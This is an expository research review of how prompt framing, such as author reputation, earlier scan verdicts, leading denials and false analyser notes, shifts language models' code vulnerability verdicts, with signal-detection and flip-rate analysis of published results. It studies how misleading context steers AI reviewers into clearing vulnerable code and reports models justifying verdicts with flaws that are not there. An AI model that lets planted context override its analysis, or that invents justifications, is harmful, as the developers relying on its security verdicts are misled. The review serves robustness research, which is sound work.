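# Whether reasoning models and larger scale reduce framing sensitivity in code security judgments

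## What framing sensitivity means and how it is measured

Framing sensitivity is the degree to which a language model changes its verdict on a piece of code when the wording or context around the code changes but the code itself does not. Developers now use large language models to search programs for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an attacker can exploit. A model may label the same program "safe" when the prompt names a senior engineer as the author and "vulnerable" when it names a beginner, in which case one of the two answers is wrong.

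Two obvious ways to try to reduce framing sensitivity are to use a larger or newer model, or one that reasons at length before it answers. Testing either requires careful definitions, because researchers use "scale" and "reasoning" to mean quite different things, and because a model's score on one measure can stay steady while many of its individual verdicts change.

### The task, and one small function

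A model is given source code and an instruction, and returns a verdict of vulnerable or safe, often with a location and a short explanation. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the detector as a function f(C, S), where S is the code, C is the rest of the prompt, and the output is 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe. Earlier evaluations mostly treated the verdict as depending on S alone, but PR-Agent and CodeRabbit, two products that review proposed code changes, also include the contributor's title and description in the prompt.

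*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires a root cause as well as a verdict, and counts a correct "vulnerable" with the wrong cause as a miss. This stricter standard matters for rationalization, where a model takes its answer from the prompt and justifies it instead of deriving one from the code. The verdict alone is enough to start with when measuring framing sensitivity.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) uses a real case from the gpac multimedia project as its illustration. The following C function is an invented simplification of that case.

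```c
1  static int table[256];
2
3  int lookup(int id)
4  {
5      if (id > 255)
6          return -1;
7      return table[id];
8  }
```

The array has 256 entries, numbered 0 to 255. Line 5 rejects an index that is too large, but `id` is a signed number, so a caller can pass −1 and line 7 will read memory before the array. Changing the condition on line 5 to `if (id < 0 || id > 255)` fixes this.

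Security researchers would classify this flaw as CWE-125, out-of-bounds read. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number refers to a class of weakness, while a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number refers to one catalogued vulnerability in one real product. The invented function therefore has a CWE but no CVE, whereas the flaws in most of the datasets below come from fixes to real software.

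A vulnerable and patched pair is the same function before and after a fix. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, the most widely used collection of such pairs. PrimeVul's test set has 435 pairs, and the two functions in each share at least 80% of their text, according to *AEGIS* (2026), which tests a detection method on the same pairs. Whole files differ even less. In the 250 pairs that *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) drew from another dataset, the median file has 707 lines and the median patch has five.

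Pairs matter because a detector that flags everything scores perfectly on vulnerable code alone. On a pair, it has to flag the vulnerable function and clear the other. *TREAT* (2025), an evaluation framework for code models, lists four possible results: both labels correct, both functions flagged, both cleared, and the two labels reversed. A detector that flagged each function at random with probability p would get a share p(1 − p) of pairs right and reverse the same share. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, therefore subtract the reversed share from the correct one.

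The labels can also depend on code the model never sees. Whether a negative `id` can reach `lookup` depends on its callers, but many benchmarks show the model only the function. Some verdicts are therefore marked wrong when the right answer can't be determined from the code shown. This matters less for a study of framing than for a study of accuracy, because the right answer is the same under both framings.

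### Four changes that should leave the verdict alone

The edits in this section should not change the verdict, unlike the patch, which is a small edit that should. These edits differ from one another in what they show the model.

A neutral paraphrase rewords the request without favouring either answer. The baseline prompt of Shahriar and colleagues is "Review the following code to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable." For `lookup`, a neutral paraphrase could be "Does this function have a security flaw? Answer safe or vulnerable." Neutrality is a matter of degree, though. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared plain code-review language with requests that added an authorization to inspect the code or professional security vocabulary, and results changed with the wording although the code and the task stayed the same. Another prompt pair from Shahriar and colleagues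 is further from neutral. One version asks the model to verify that code follows secure coding guidelines, and the other asks it to identify potential violations of them. A reviewer might treat these as the same task, but Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that they are not logically equivalent.

A **leading prompt** states or presupposes the answer. Alexopoulos and colleagues used five versions of one prompt: a neutral one, a weak hint that bugs may exist, a strong statement that a specific type of vulnerability is present, a weak hint that the code is secure, and a strong statement that the specific type is absent. For `lookup`, the strong versions would be "this function contains an out-of-bounds read" and "this function contains no out-of-bounds read". The first is true of the vulnerable `lookup` and false of the patched one. A model that merely repeated that claim would look like an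 excellent detector if tested only on vulnerable code.

Some prompts keep the request neutral but add a claim, true or not, about the code's author or an earlier scan. In one version used by Shahriar and colleagues, the author is either a principal security engineer who used to work at Google's Project Zero, a well-known vulnerability research team, or a newly hired junior developer. In a second version, the author is either a contributor with thousands of merged patches or a first-time contributor with none. For the earlier scan, the added claim is that an automated analysis marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE or, in softer wording, that the code passed or did not pass its pre-merge checks.

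One can object that such context is evidence, and that a sensible reviewer would look harder at a beginner's code. Shahriar and colleagues reply that looking harder at a patched function should turn up nothing, so a model that used the context sensibly would flag more of the vulnerable functions without flagging more of the patched ones. Liu and Gao address the objection differently, by adding notes to their prompts in the style of a static analyser (a program that inspects code without running it), each about a specific operation that the model can check. For `lookup`, a false reassuring note would say that line 6 tests `id >= 0` before the array access, when line 6 is actually `return -1;`. On the patched version, a false alarming note would say that the lower-bound check is missing. They compare each false note with a true note about the same operation, so the mere presence of a note cannot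 explain a difference in verdicts.

**A meaning-preserving change to the code.** The prompt stays as it was, and the surface of the program changes:

```c
static int table[256];

int fn_a(int k)
{
    int spare = 0;
    if (k > 255)
        return -1;
    return table[k];
}
```

The names differ and there is a new, useless variable, but −1 still reads memory before the array. Lu and colleagues applied 26 kinds of edit like these, including renaming and inserting dead code, to 100 programs from Juliet, a suite of small synthetic test programs. After removing comments and function names that gave the label away, they marked the lines that cause each flaw and kept them unchanged, a stricter rule than the example above follows. Every edited program had to compile and pass a review by two people, and five needed repair before they passed. These checks matter because an edit meant to be harmless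 can add a second flaw. If the useless line above had been `int spare = k * 3;`, a large `k` would overflow the integer.

Only leading prompts and context about the author or a scan are framings in the strict sense, because only they suggest an answer. The paraphrase is a control for them. The code edit tests a related property, which is whether the verdict depends on what the program does or on how the code looks.

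A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that it "resists framing" is incomplete unless the framing is specified. The tests change different things. A paraphrase adds no information, a leading prompt supplies an answer to agree with, a scan result adds something like testimony, and renaming a variable changes the code being analyzed. Training a model to discount flattering descriptions of an author does not necessarily teach it to follow an index through unfamiliar names. Results also vary from one framing to another. On C and C++ code, Shahriar and colleagues found that the share of vulnerable functions GPT-5.2 flagged moved by about 1 percentage point when they changed the contributor's record, and by 21 points when they changed a sentence about the consequences of a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share differed by less than 1 point between the security engineer and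 the junior developer, and by 28 points between the SAFE and VULNERABLE scan results. For Mistral Small 3, the direction of the effect depended on the wording. It flagged less code with the blunt "vulnerable" scan result than with the "safe" one, but more with the softer pre-merge version.

### Gaps and flips

Recall is the share of vulnerable samples that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of patched or safe samples that it flags. To compare two framings, Shahriar and colleagues take recall under the alarming one minus recall under the reassuring one:

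ΔR = R(alarming) − R(reassuring)

A positive ΔR means that the alarming framing produced more detections. The same difference is also computed for the false positive rate. Together, the two can be used to distinguish a threshold shift, a change in how readily the model flags anything, from a change in discrimination, its ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code.

Both gaps are averages over a dataset. The flip rate works sample by sample: it is the share of samples whose verdict differs between the two framings. Suppose that among N functions, a are flagged only under the alarming framing and b only under the reassuring one. Then

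gap = (a − b) / N  and  flip rate = (a + b) / N

The flip rate can never be smaller than the size of the gap, and it can be much larger. Take an invented test on 100 vulnerable and patched pairs:

| | Flagged under both framings | Flagged only under the alarming one | Flagged only under the reassuring one | Cleared under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 vulnerable functions | 45 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
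| 100 patched functions | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

Recall is 60% under both framings (45 + 15 = 60 each time) and the false positive rate is 40%, so both gaps are zero. But the verdict changes with the framing for 30 of the vulnerable functions and 20 of the patched ones, a flip rate of 25% over the whole set. The gaps miss these changes because those in one direction cancel out those in the other.

The usual significance test, McNemar's, which both Shahriar and colleagues and Liu and Gao use, checks whether a and b differ by more than chance would allow. When both are 15, the p-value is 1, the highest possible, even though 30 verdicts changed. A non-significant difference is therefore weak evidence that verdicts stayed the same.

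Opposite flips nearly cancel out in real models too. When the author changed from the junior developer to the security engineer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict from vulnerable to safe on 12 vulnerable functions and from safe to vulnerable on 15. The net change was only three functions, but 27 verdicts flipped, about 6% of the 435 in the set. Liu and Gao report a similar case for Alibaba's qwen-plus on 83 vulnerable functions. The model caught six functions with true notes but missed them with false reassuring ones, and it did the reverse on five. Accuracy fell by one percentage point, although 13% of the verdicts changed.

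### Framing or chance

The counts cannot establish that the author's reputation caused those 27 flips through two opposite influences, as Shahriar and colleagues interpret them. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The same prompt can therefore produce different verdicts on different runs, and even a temperature of zero does not fully prevent this in practice.

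The first row of the invented table could arise even if framing had no influence. Suppose the model always flags 30 of the 100 vulnerable functions, never flags 10, and has a 50% chance of flagging each of the other 60. In two independent runs of the same prompt, on average both would flag 45 functions, only the first would flag 15, only the second would flag 15, and neither would flag 25, the same numbers as in the first row. In general, if a model flags a function with probability q, two independent runs disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 18% for q = 0.9 and 50% for q = 0.5.

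A flip rate between two framings means little without the flip rate between two runs of the same framing, because only the excess is due to the framing. Liu and Gao ran into this problem while testing an explanation for why models follow some notes and not others. They sorted functions by the model's initial verdict and counted how many verdicts changed, but dropped the explanation because irrelevant edits to the prompt produced similar flip rates. Much of the change was regression to the mean. Some of the functions that a model called safe the first time were close to 50/50, so almost any second attempt would change the verdict on a share of them.

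Repeating an experiment also shows how much averages vary when nothing else changes. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports three rounds of the same experiment on WordPress-style plugins, in which the detection rate changed between rounds for every model but one. Shahriar and colleagues repeated their conditions three times on 360 functions, leaving out Gemini because of its long running time, and found a mean standard deviation of 3.33 percentage points. Variation of that size could explain a 2-point gap but not a 20-point one. Of 42 recall gaps, 37 were clearly different from zero. The other five all came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they included both of Claude's author comparisons.

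Cichoń and Dmitruk sample each function three times and keep the majority verdict. For a function that the model flags 80% of the time, this cuts the chance that two measurements disagree from 32% to about 19%, but it doesn't change that chance for a function flagged 50% of the time. They also warn that on a benchmark of 200 pairs, a difference of 0.03 between two models in the share of correct pairs is at the level of noise.

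### What "scale" and "reasoning" refer to

Scale can mean the number of parameters, the adjustable numerical weights inside a model. It can also mean training compute, the total arithmetic done in training, which grows with the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Loosely, it can mean product generation, a vendor's newer release as opposed to an older one. These often increase together, but they don't have to. To test whether their models had too few parameters, Ding and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also differed in vendor and training. The six models of Alexopoulos and colleagues range from GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, small models of an earlier generation, to Claude Opus 4.5, which is both newer and from the top of its vendor's range. If Opus is less sensitive to framing than Haiku, the reason could be its size, its generation or its training.

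"Reasoning" is just as ambiguous. In 2024 it usually meant prompting a model for intermediate steps, which is what Ding and colleagues tested. It can also mean a trained reasoning phase, in which the model writes a long chain of steps before its answer, or a larger allowance for those steps, set through an "effort" setting or a limit on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Liu and Gao's design involves all three. They prompt every model to reason step by step, so the standard models write out steps too. Two of their configurations are the same DeepSeek model with the trained phase off and on. The reasoning models run at low effort because at the default effort they often used up 32,000 tokens before reaching a verdict. The limit is 8,000 tokens for standard models and 32,000 for reasoning models, so even the unusually close DeepSeek comparison varies both the trained phase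 and the token limit.

A low limit on output tokens can cause missing verdicts that are mistaken for changes in a model's judgment. In the samples that Cichoń and Dmitruk collected, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict line 19.3% of the time with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 0.6% with 4,096, and never with 32,768. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, still lacked a verdict in 11% of samples at 4,096. Scoring a missing verdict as "not flagged" lowers measured recall for reasons unrelated to the code or the framing. Limits on answer length can also put standard models at a disadvantage. Shahriar and colleagues allowed ten words of explanation and acknowledge that this may constrain a model's reasoning. That limit leaves a standard model almost no room for written steps, while a reasoning model may have finished its steps before the visible answer begins.

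A fair test of reasoning compares the same weights with reasoning switched on and off, using the same prompt and enough tokens for both versions to finish. A fair test of scale compares models of different sizes from one family, with the same training recipe and reasoning setting. The Qwen3 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk include, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, come close to this. Both tests must also keep the functions, framings, output format, temperature and number of runs the same. Many published comparisons fall well short of these conditions. For example, Lu and colleagues compare six standard models, including GPT-3.5 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with four reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The two groups differ in size, vendor and generation as well as in reasoning.

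Models also need comparable starting points, which an experimenter cannot simply set. A model that flags 98% of vulnerable functions under a neutral prompt can gain at most two percentage points under an alarming one, so a small gap there doesn't show that the model resists framing. The same model's recall may drop much more under a reassuring prompt. Studies should therefore report every gap with the recall and false positive rate under the neutral prompt, and include results for framings that push in each direction.

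## A change in willingness to flag or a change in ability to detect

A lower threshold for flagging code and a better ability to detect vulnerabilities can both raise recall. The false positive rate helps tell them apart, but comparing percentages by eye is unreliable near 0% or 100%, where rates have little room to change. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, corrects for this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as separating how well a judge can tell two states apart from how cautiously the judge sets the criterion for responding.

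### Discrimination and threshold as two numbers

Picture a detector that gives every function a suspicion score and flags the functions whose score exceeds a threshold. The scores of vulnerable functions form one bell curve and those of patched functions form another with the same spread. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′, the measure of discrimination. The position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the centres, is c. If the midpoint is at zero, then

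recall = Φ(d′/2 − c)  and  false positive rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The function z reverses Φ and turns a share back into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applying z to both equations and then subtracting or adding them gives

d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½[z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

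A d′ of zero means the detector flags vulnerable and patched code equally often. A lower c means it flags code more readily. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas for both. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to language models that refuse unsafe requests, and reports that system prompts affect c more than d′.

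Here is an invented detector under a neutral prompt and under three alarming prompts with different effects:

| | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Prompt that moves only the threshold | 90% | 59% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Prompt that damages only discrimination | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Prompt that does both | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |

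For the neutral prompt, z(0.70) = 0.52 and z(0.30) = −0.52, so d′ = 1.05 and c = 0. The prompt that moves only the threshold raises recall by 20 percentage points and false positives by 29. The detector still tells vulnerable code from safe code exactly as well as before, although comparing those two increases would suggest it got worse. Recall rose less because it started closer to 100%. The prompt that changes both the threshold and the ability to detect raises recall by 10 points, while d′ falls by almost half.

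These formulas hold only if the two curves have the same spread. If the spreads differ, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved, and a single pair of rates per prompt is not enough to check whether they differ.

### Eight models, three kinds of context

Shahriar and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on vulnerability verdicts. They tested five open-weight models (Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and Mistral Small 3) and three commercial ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The C and C++ code came from PrimeVul's 435 pairs of vulnerable and patched code. The 1,242 Java and 970 Python samples came from CleanVul and were all vulnerable. The Java and Python results therefore have no false positive rates, so only the C and C++ results can be used to distinguish a threshold shift from a change in discrimination.

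The contexts concerned the author's status, the framing of the task or the verdict of an earlier scan. Each type had two wordings, each with a reassuring and an alarming version. One wording of the task framing contrasted verifying guidelines with finding violations. The other described consequences, either a gain in the reassuring version (recognizing safe code keeps development moving and avoids delays from false alarms) or a loss in the alarming version (missing vulnerable code can lead to a security breach).

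Shahriar and colleagues compare the three kinds of context by dividing the size of each recall gap by the model's recall under the neutral prompt, then averaging over languages and wordings. This relative susceptibility was 33.2% for task framing, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for author status. Of the 144 recall gaps behind these averages, 133 were statistically significant.

Task framing was also the most consistent influence. Every model flagged more vulnerable code under the alarming version of both wordings, including the three commercial models. On C and C++ code, the recall gaps in percentage points were:

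| | Gain or loss | Verify or find violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9 | 5.6 |

Most of the gap between the gain and loss wordings came from the sentence about gains, which lowered recall by 25 points from its neutral level, averaged over the eight models. The sentence about losses left recall almost unchanged. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate vulnerability detection with the danger of a breach, so a warning about breaches adds little, while a reminder about delays gives them an unusual reason to call code safe. With the other pair of wordings, the larger effect was an increase in recall. Asking for violations raised it by 16 points, while asking for verification lowered it by less than 4.

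### False positives moved with recall

The central result is that a context that raised recall by 20 points typically raised the false positive rate on patched functions by about 20 points too. Shahriar and colleagues plotted the gap in false positives against the gap in recall for each of the 48 combinations of model and wording on C and C++ code. The fitted line has a slope of 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.916 to 1.073), and the correlation is r = 0.965. Precision, the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, mostly stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 on a dataset where flagging at random would give 0.50. Repeating the experiment at temperature zero on a smaller sample, without Gemini, gave nearly the same line. Shahriar and colleagues compare the context to a volume knob that sets how readily a model flags code as vulnerable.

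This is good evidence that alarming contexts do not make models better detectors. It is weaker evidence that reassuring or alarming contexts do not harm discrimination, because most of these models had almost no ability to discriminate under the neutral prompt. Applying the formulas to the published rates for that prompt gives a d′ between −0.06 and 0.14 for the five open models. Llama 4, for example, flagged 91.3% of the vulnerable functions and 90.8% of the patched ones. A detector that can't distinguish a function from its patched version will usually give both the same verdict, so any context that changes one rate should change the other by about as much, producing a slope near 1.

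The commercial models discriminated somewhat better, which makes them more informative:

| | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, neutral | 90.1% | 86.0% | 0.21 | −1.18 |
| GPT-5.2, gain | 69.1% | 67.1% | 0.06 | −0.47 |
| GPT-5.2, loss | 90.5% | 88.7% | 0.10 | −1.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, neutral | 73.1% | 63.5% | 0.27 | −0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, gain | 53.5% | 48.6% | 0.12 | −0.03 |
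| Claude Sonnet 4.6, loss | 67.1% | 67.3% | −0.01 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, neutral | 91.7% | 80.0% | 0.54 | −1.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, gain | 73.6% | 66.7% | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, loss | 93.5% | 87.3% | 0.37 | −1.33 |

The sentence about gains moved the threshold of all three models by roughly half a standard deviation or more. But d′ was also lower under both sentences than under the neutral prompt, for every model. With 435 functions of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.1, so most of these drops could be noise. Gemini's drop from 0.54 to 0.20 is less likely to be noise, although it is one comparison picked from many and depends on the equal-spread assumption. This framing seems to have mostly moved the threshold, and it may also have reduced the best detector's ability to tell the two kinds of function apart.

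The pattern is clearer with a hard scan result. When the prompt described the code as marked VULNERABLE rather than SAFE by an automated analysis, Claude's recall rose from 61% to 89% and its false positive rate from 51% to 84%. Its ability to discriminate barely changed, with a d′ of 0.25 under one label and 0.26 under the other. Its threshold for flagging code fell by almost a full standard deviation, as c went from −0.16 to −1.11.

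That case also shows a problem with the "utility index" that Shahriar and colleagues use to test whether a context could help. The index is the rise in recall over the neutral prompt minus the rise in false positives. It was positive for only 14 of the 48 combinations, all of them from open models. Claude with the VULNERABLE label scores −4.1, although its d′ barely differs from the neutral 0.27. Like the invented detector, Claude had more room to add false positives than detections. The index supports the claim that context rarely helps, but its negative values do not by themselves show that context makes a commercial model worse at the task.

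### Small gaps that hide movement

Commercial models look most stable when two authors are compared, although Claude's gap was near zero only because 12 flips one way and 15 the other nearly cancelled out. Claude flagged 73% of the vulnerable functions when the prompt named no author, but 83% when it named the engineer and 82% when it named the junior developer. False positives rose from 63% to about 80% and 78% respectively. Mentioning either author made Claude more willing to flag code, but subtracting one author's result from the other's removes that shared shift.

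The near-zero effect did not carry over to other languages either. On Java code, Claude flagged 71% of the vulnerable samples when the engineer was named as author and 61% when the junior developer was, a gap in the unexpected direction. Similarly, on C and C++ code, GPT-5.2 flagged 23 vulnerable functions only under the engineer's name and 5 only under the junior developer's. Small average gaps on one dataset are therefore poor evidence that the named author doesn't affect a model's judgments.

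### Which flaws were most affected

Shahriar and colleagues also sorted the 14 most common CWE classes into two groups. Flaws in the first group, such as dividing by zero or using memory after the program has released it, require a reader to follow values or the program's state. Flaws in the second, such as an out-of-bounds write, often show a recognizable pattern, such as a copy without a length check. Two of the researchers sorted the classes independently and agreed on 13 of them.

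Framing generally affected flaws that need semantic reasoning more than pattern-based flaws. For author status, the average recall gap was 17.0 points for semantic flaws and 8.6 for pattern-based ones. The gaps were 16.8 and 10.5 for an earlier verdict, and 23.2 and 18.0 for a request to verify guidelines versus one to find violations. The exception was gain versus loss framing, where the gaps were nearly equal at 25.7 and 24.8. The sentence about gains suppressed detection so strongly that even easily recognized flaws went unflagged.

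The proposed explanation is that verdicts on subtle flaws lie closer to the threshold, so a small shift is enough to change them. That is plausible, but the difference in percentage points overstates how differently the models treated the two groups. In the four models for which Shahriar and colleagues give an average, neutral recall was 91% for pattern-based flaws and 79% for the rest. If a context raised the threshold by half a standard deviation for both groups, recall would fall by about 11 points for pattern-based flaws and 17 for the rest. Much of the observed difference could therefore come from the same threshold shift acting on flaws of different difficulty.

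### When a changed verdict may be sensible

The objection that context is evidence is stronger when the prompt mentions an earlier scan than when it mentions a junior author, because a scan result is about the code itself. Unless the scanner is worthless, a model may be right to consider its result.

The slope near 1 supports the first reply from Shahriar and colleagues, that closer inspection should not produce more false positives. Their second reply is that a respected author's name does not remove a flaw, yet such names often lowered recall below its neutral level, so models cleared vulnerable code that they could flag correctly without the name. They conclude that models use context to skip the analysis, and add that models often justified a new "vulnerable" verdict by citing a flaw that was not there.

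The replies work against a reviewer who can settle the question by looking harder. They don't work as well against one who remains unsure after looking. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, a study of animals that sort stimuli into categories, calculates where an ideal judge would put the threshold. The answer depends on how common each category is and on the reward for each correct response. For a detector with equal-spread curves and equally costly errors, the best threshold is

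c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p]

where p is the probability, before looking at the code, that the function is vulnerable. With p = 0.5 this gives c = 0. The invented detector that went from 70% and 30% to 90% and 59% did what an ideal judge with its eyesight would do on learning that p was 0.69. Its false positives nearly doubled, and no reasoning error was involved.

Because of the division by d′, the less a detector can learn from the code, the more it should rely on everything else. With d′ = 0.1, about the level of the open models, a judge who puts p at 0.55 should flag roughly 98% of all functions. Large swings in flagging are therefore compatible with a very weak detector making sensible use of weak evidence. Even the sentence about delays from false alarms could count as information about which mistakes the user minds most, although a user who asks whether code is safe presumably wants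 a factual answer, not one adjusted to avoid those mistakes.

Other results fit the sensible reading badly. The second author wording described a record of efficient or inefficient code, which is unrelated to security, yet it moved the open models' recall by an average of 24.2 points, compared with 18.5 for the security engineer wording. GPT-5.2's recall was 9 points lower than under the neutral prompt when it was told that a scan had marked the code VULNERABLE. Mistral Small 3 responded in opposite directions to the blunt and softer scan results, which no single view of scanner reliability would produce.

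Models can also give real information too much weight. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were written by AI, and the prompt stated what share of the texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons, always toward "AI", while d′ changed by only 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. An ideal judge would also move its threshold, but after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, five of six model families moved theirs further than the stated share justified. If models reviewing code behave the same way, they could have a legitimate reason to shift their threshold and still shift it too far.

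The objection is therefore right that a matching rise in recall and false positives can't show that a model was irrational to use the context. But the rise does still show that the extra detections did not come from better analysis of the code, which is what matters to someone who relies on the verdict. Testing whether models use context well requires context that is true for some functions and false for others, as in Liu and Gao's matched notes. Shahriar and colleagues attached every context to every function, so none of it could help separate vulnerable code from patched code.

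### What the comparison between models can support

Open models were more susceptible than commercial ones by a factor of about 6 for author status, 1.7 for task framing and 2.4 for an earlier verdict. These ratios use relative susceptibility, which divides each change by the model's neutral recall and so, as Shahriar and colleagues point out, magnifies changes in models with low neutral recall. For example, switching between gain and loss framing moved DeepSeek V3.1 by 19.8 points and GPT-5.2 by 21.5. Divided by neutral recall on the same code, those gaps become 61% and 24%, which makes DeepSeek look far more susceptible even though it moved less. Open models are still more susceptible overall without the division. On C and C++ code, the average gap for task framing was about 27 points in the open models and 15 in the commercial ones.

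This difference can't be attributed to scale, because the two groups also differ in vendor and training, as well as probably in size, and the commercial models discriminate better. The closest thing to a comparison within one family is between Llama 3.3 and the newer Llama 4 Maverick, whose recall gaps on C and C++ code averaged 32 and 17 points respectively. But Llama 4 flagged over 90% of all samples under the neutral prompt, so alarming contexts could hardly raise that rate. The sentence about gains, which discourages flagging, still cut its recall by 37 points.

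The effect of reasoning is even harder to isolate. Besides the ten-word limit on explanations, the full prompt in the appendix tells the model not to explain its thinking and to write nothing before the structured answer. Shahriar and colleagues do not report whether any model's trained reasoning phase was on, but they do report a temperature of 0.2, which suggests that it was off in GPT-5.2 and Claude. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, reasoning is off by default, and the model accepts a temperature setting only while reasoning is off. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* lists temperature changes as incompatible with Claude's reasoning mode. Reasoning was probably on in Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google's *Gemini thinking* says that users cannot switch it off. That would also fit the long running time that kept Gemini out of the repeated runs.

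So GPT-5.2 and Claude probably answered without a reasoning phase and Gemini probably with one, unless an intermediary service changed the settings. Gemini had the smallest average gap of the three on C and C++ code, at 7 points against 8 for GPT-5.2 and 12 for Claude, and the highest d′. But the sentence about gains lowered Gemini's recall by 18 points, and its 1-point difference from GPT-5.2 is too small to credit to reasoning when the models come from different companies.

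## Larger and newer models under reworded and leading prompts

Comparing models from a single vendor tests scale better than comparing models from three companies. Alexopoulos and colleagues come close to such a comparison, since three of their six models are Claude models from two generations. Their strongest framing denies that the flaw exists, which is blunter than any framing Shahriar and colleagues used.

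Alexopoulos and colleagues asked models about whole files from CrossVul, a collection of files from before and after a known vulnerability was fixed. The flaws were cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser) in PHP and JavaScript, SQL injection (which slips commands into a database query) in PHP, and out-of-bounds reads and writes in C. They dropped three vulnerable files that contained only an error message, leaving 247 vulnerable and 250 patched files. Each of the six models answered once per file under each of five framings, for a total of 14,910 queries. The results therefore show how averages changed, but not how many verdicts would have changed if the same prompt had been run twice.

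### Models told that the flaw is absent

The table compares the neutral prompt with the strong denial. The losses come from unrounded counts.

| | Recall, neutral | Recall, strong denial | Points of recall lost | False positive rate, neutral | False positive rate, strong denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 93.5 | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 59.9 | 68.4% | 5.2% |
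| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 42.9 | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 21.9 | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 16.2 | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 6.9 | 88.0% | 71.2% |

With the denial in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini went from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing. Opus 4.5's recall fell only slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant. However, its flag rate on patched files, which recall does not measure, fell by a highly significant 17 points.

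The strength of the wording also matters. A weak hint that the code was secure lowered recall by 23 points for GPT-4o-mini and 54 points for Haiku, but by less than 2 points for each of the other four models. Opus was no steadier than DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash on that prompt, and it stood out only when the prompt firmly denied that the code was vulnerable.

The models were slightly more accurate overall under the strong denial than under the neutral prompt. Accuracy here is the average of the share of vulnerable files flagged and the share of patched files cleared. It rose for every model, from 51% to 60% for Sonnet. The models flagged far too many files under the neutral prompt, and the denial corrected some of that but also made them miss more vulnerabilities.

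### How far each threshold moved

Alexopoulos and colleagues report only rates, so the values of d′ (discrimination) and c (the threshold) below were calculated from those rates for this report. A higher c means the model flags code less readily.

| | d′, neutral | d′, strong denial | c, neutral | c, strong denial | Shift in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.06 | 0.25 | −1.88 | 1.93 | 3.81 |
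| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.48 | 1.50 | 1.98 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.19 | 0.12 | −1.76 | −0.04 | 1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.57 | −1.83 | −0.41 | 1.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 0.40 | −1.58 | −0.62 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.54 | 0.66 | −1.45 | −0.89 | 0.56 |

The standard errors are roughly 0.1 to 0.25 for each d′ and 0.1 to 0.16 for each shift in c, so the order of the bottom three models is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the changes in d′ could be. Almost all of the denial's effect was on the threshold. There is no sign that it reduced the models' ability to tell vulnerable files from patched ones, though that ability was already weak.

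Opus still has the smallest shift, so its steadiness is partly real, but its small drop in recall exaggerates it. Opus started with such a low threshold for flagging files that it could raise it by 0.56 standard deviations and still flag most of them, losing only 7 points of recall. A model with Haiku's neutral recall of 68% would have lost about 22 points from the same shift.

### Is it scale?

The three Claude models lost 60, 22 and 7 points, but these results don't establish that larger models resist framing better. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of any of the three, and only Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 belong to the same generation. The paper also doesn't report reasoning settings, so readers can't tell from it whether the models differed in that respect.

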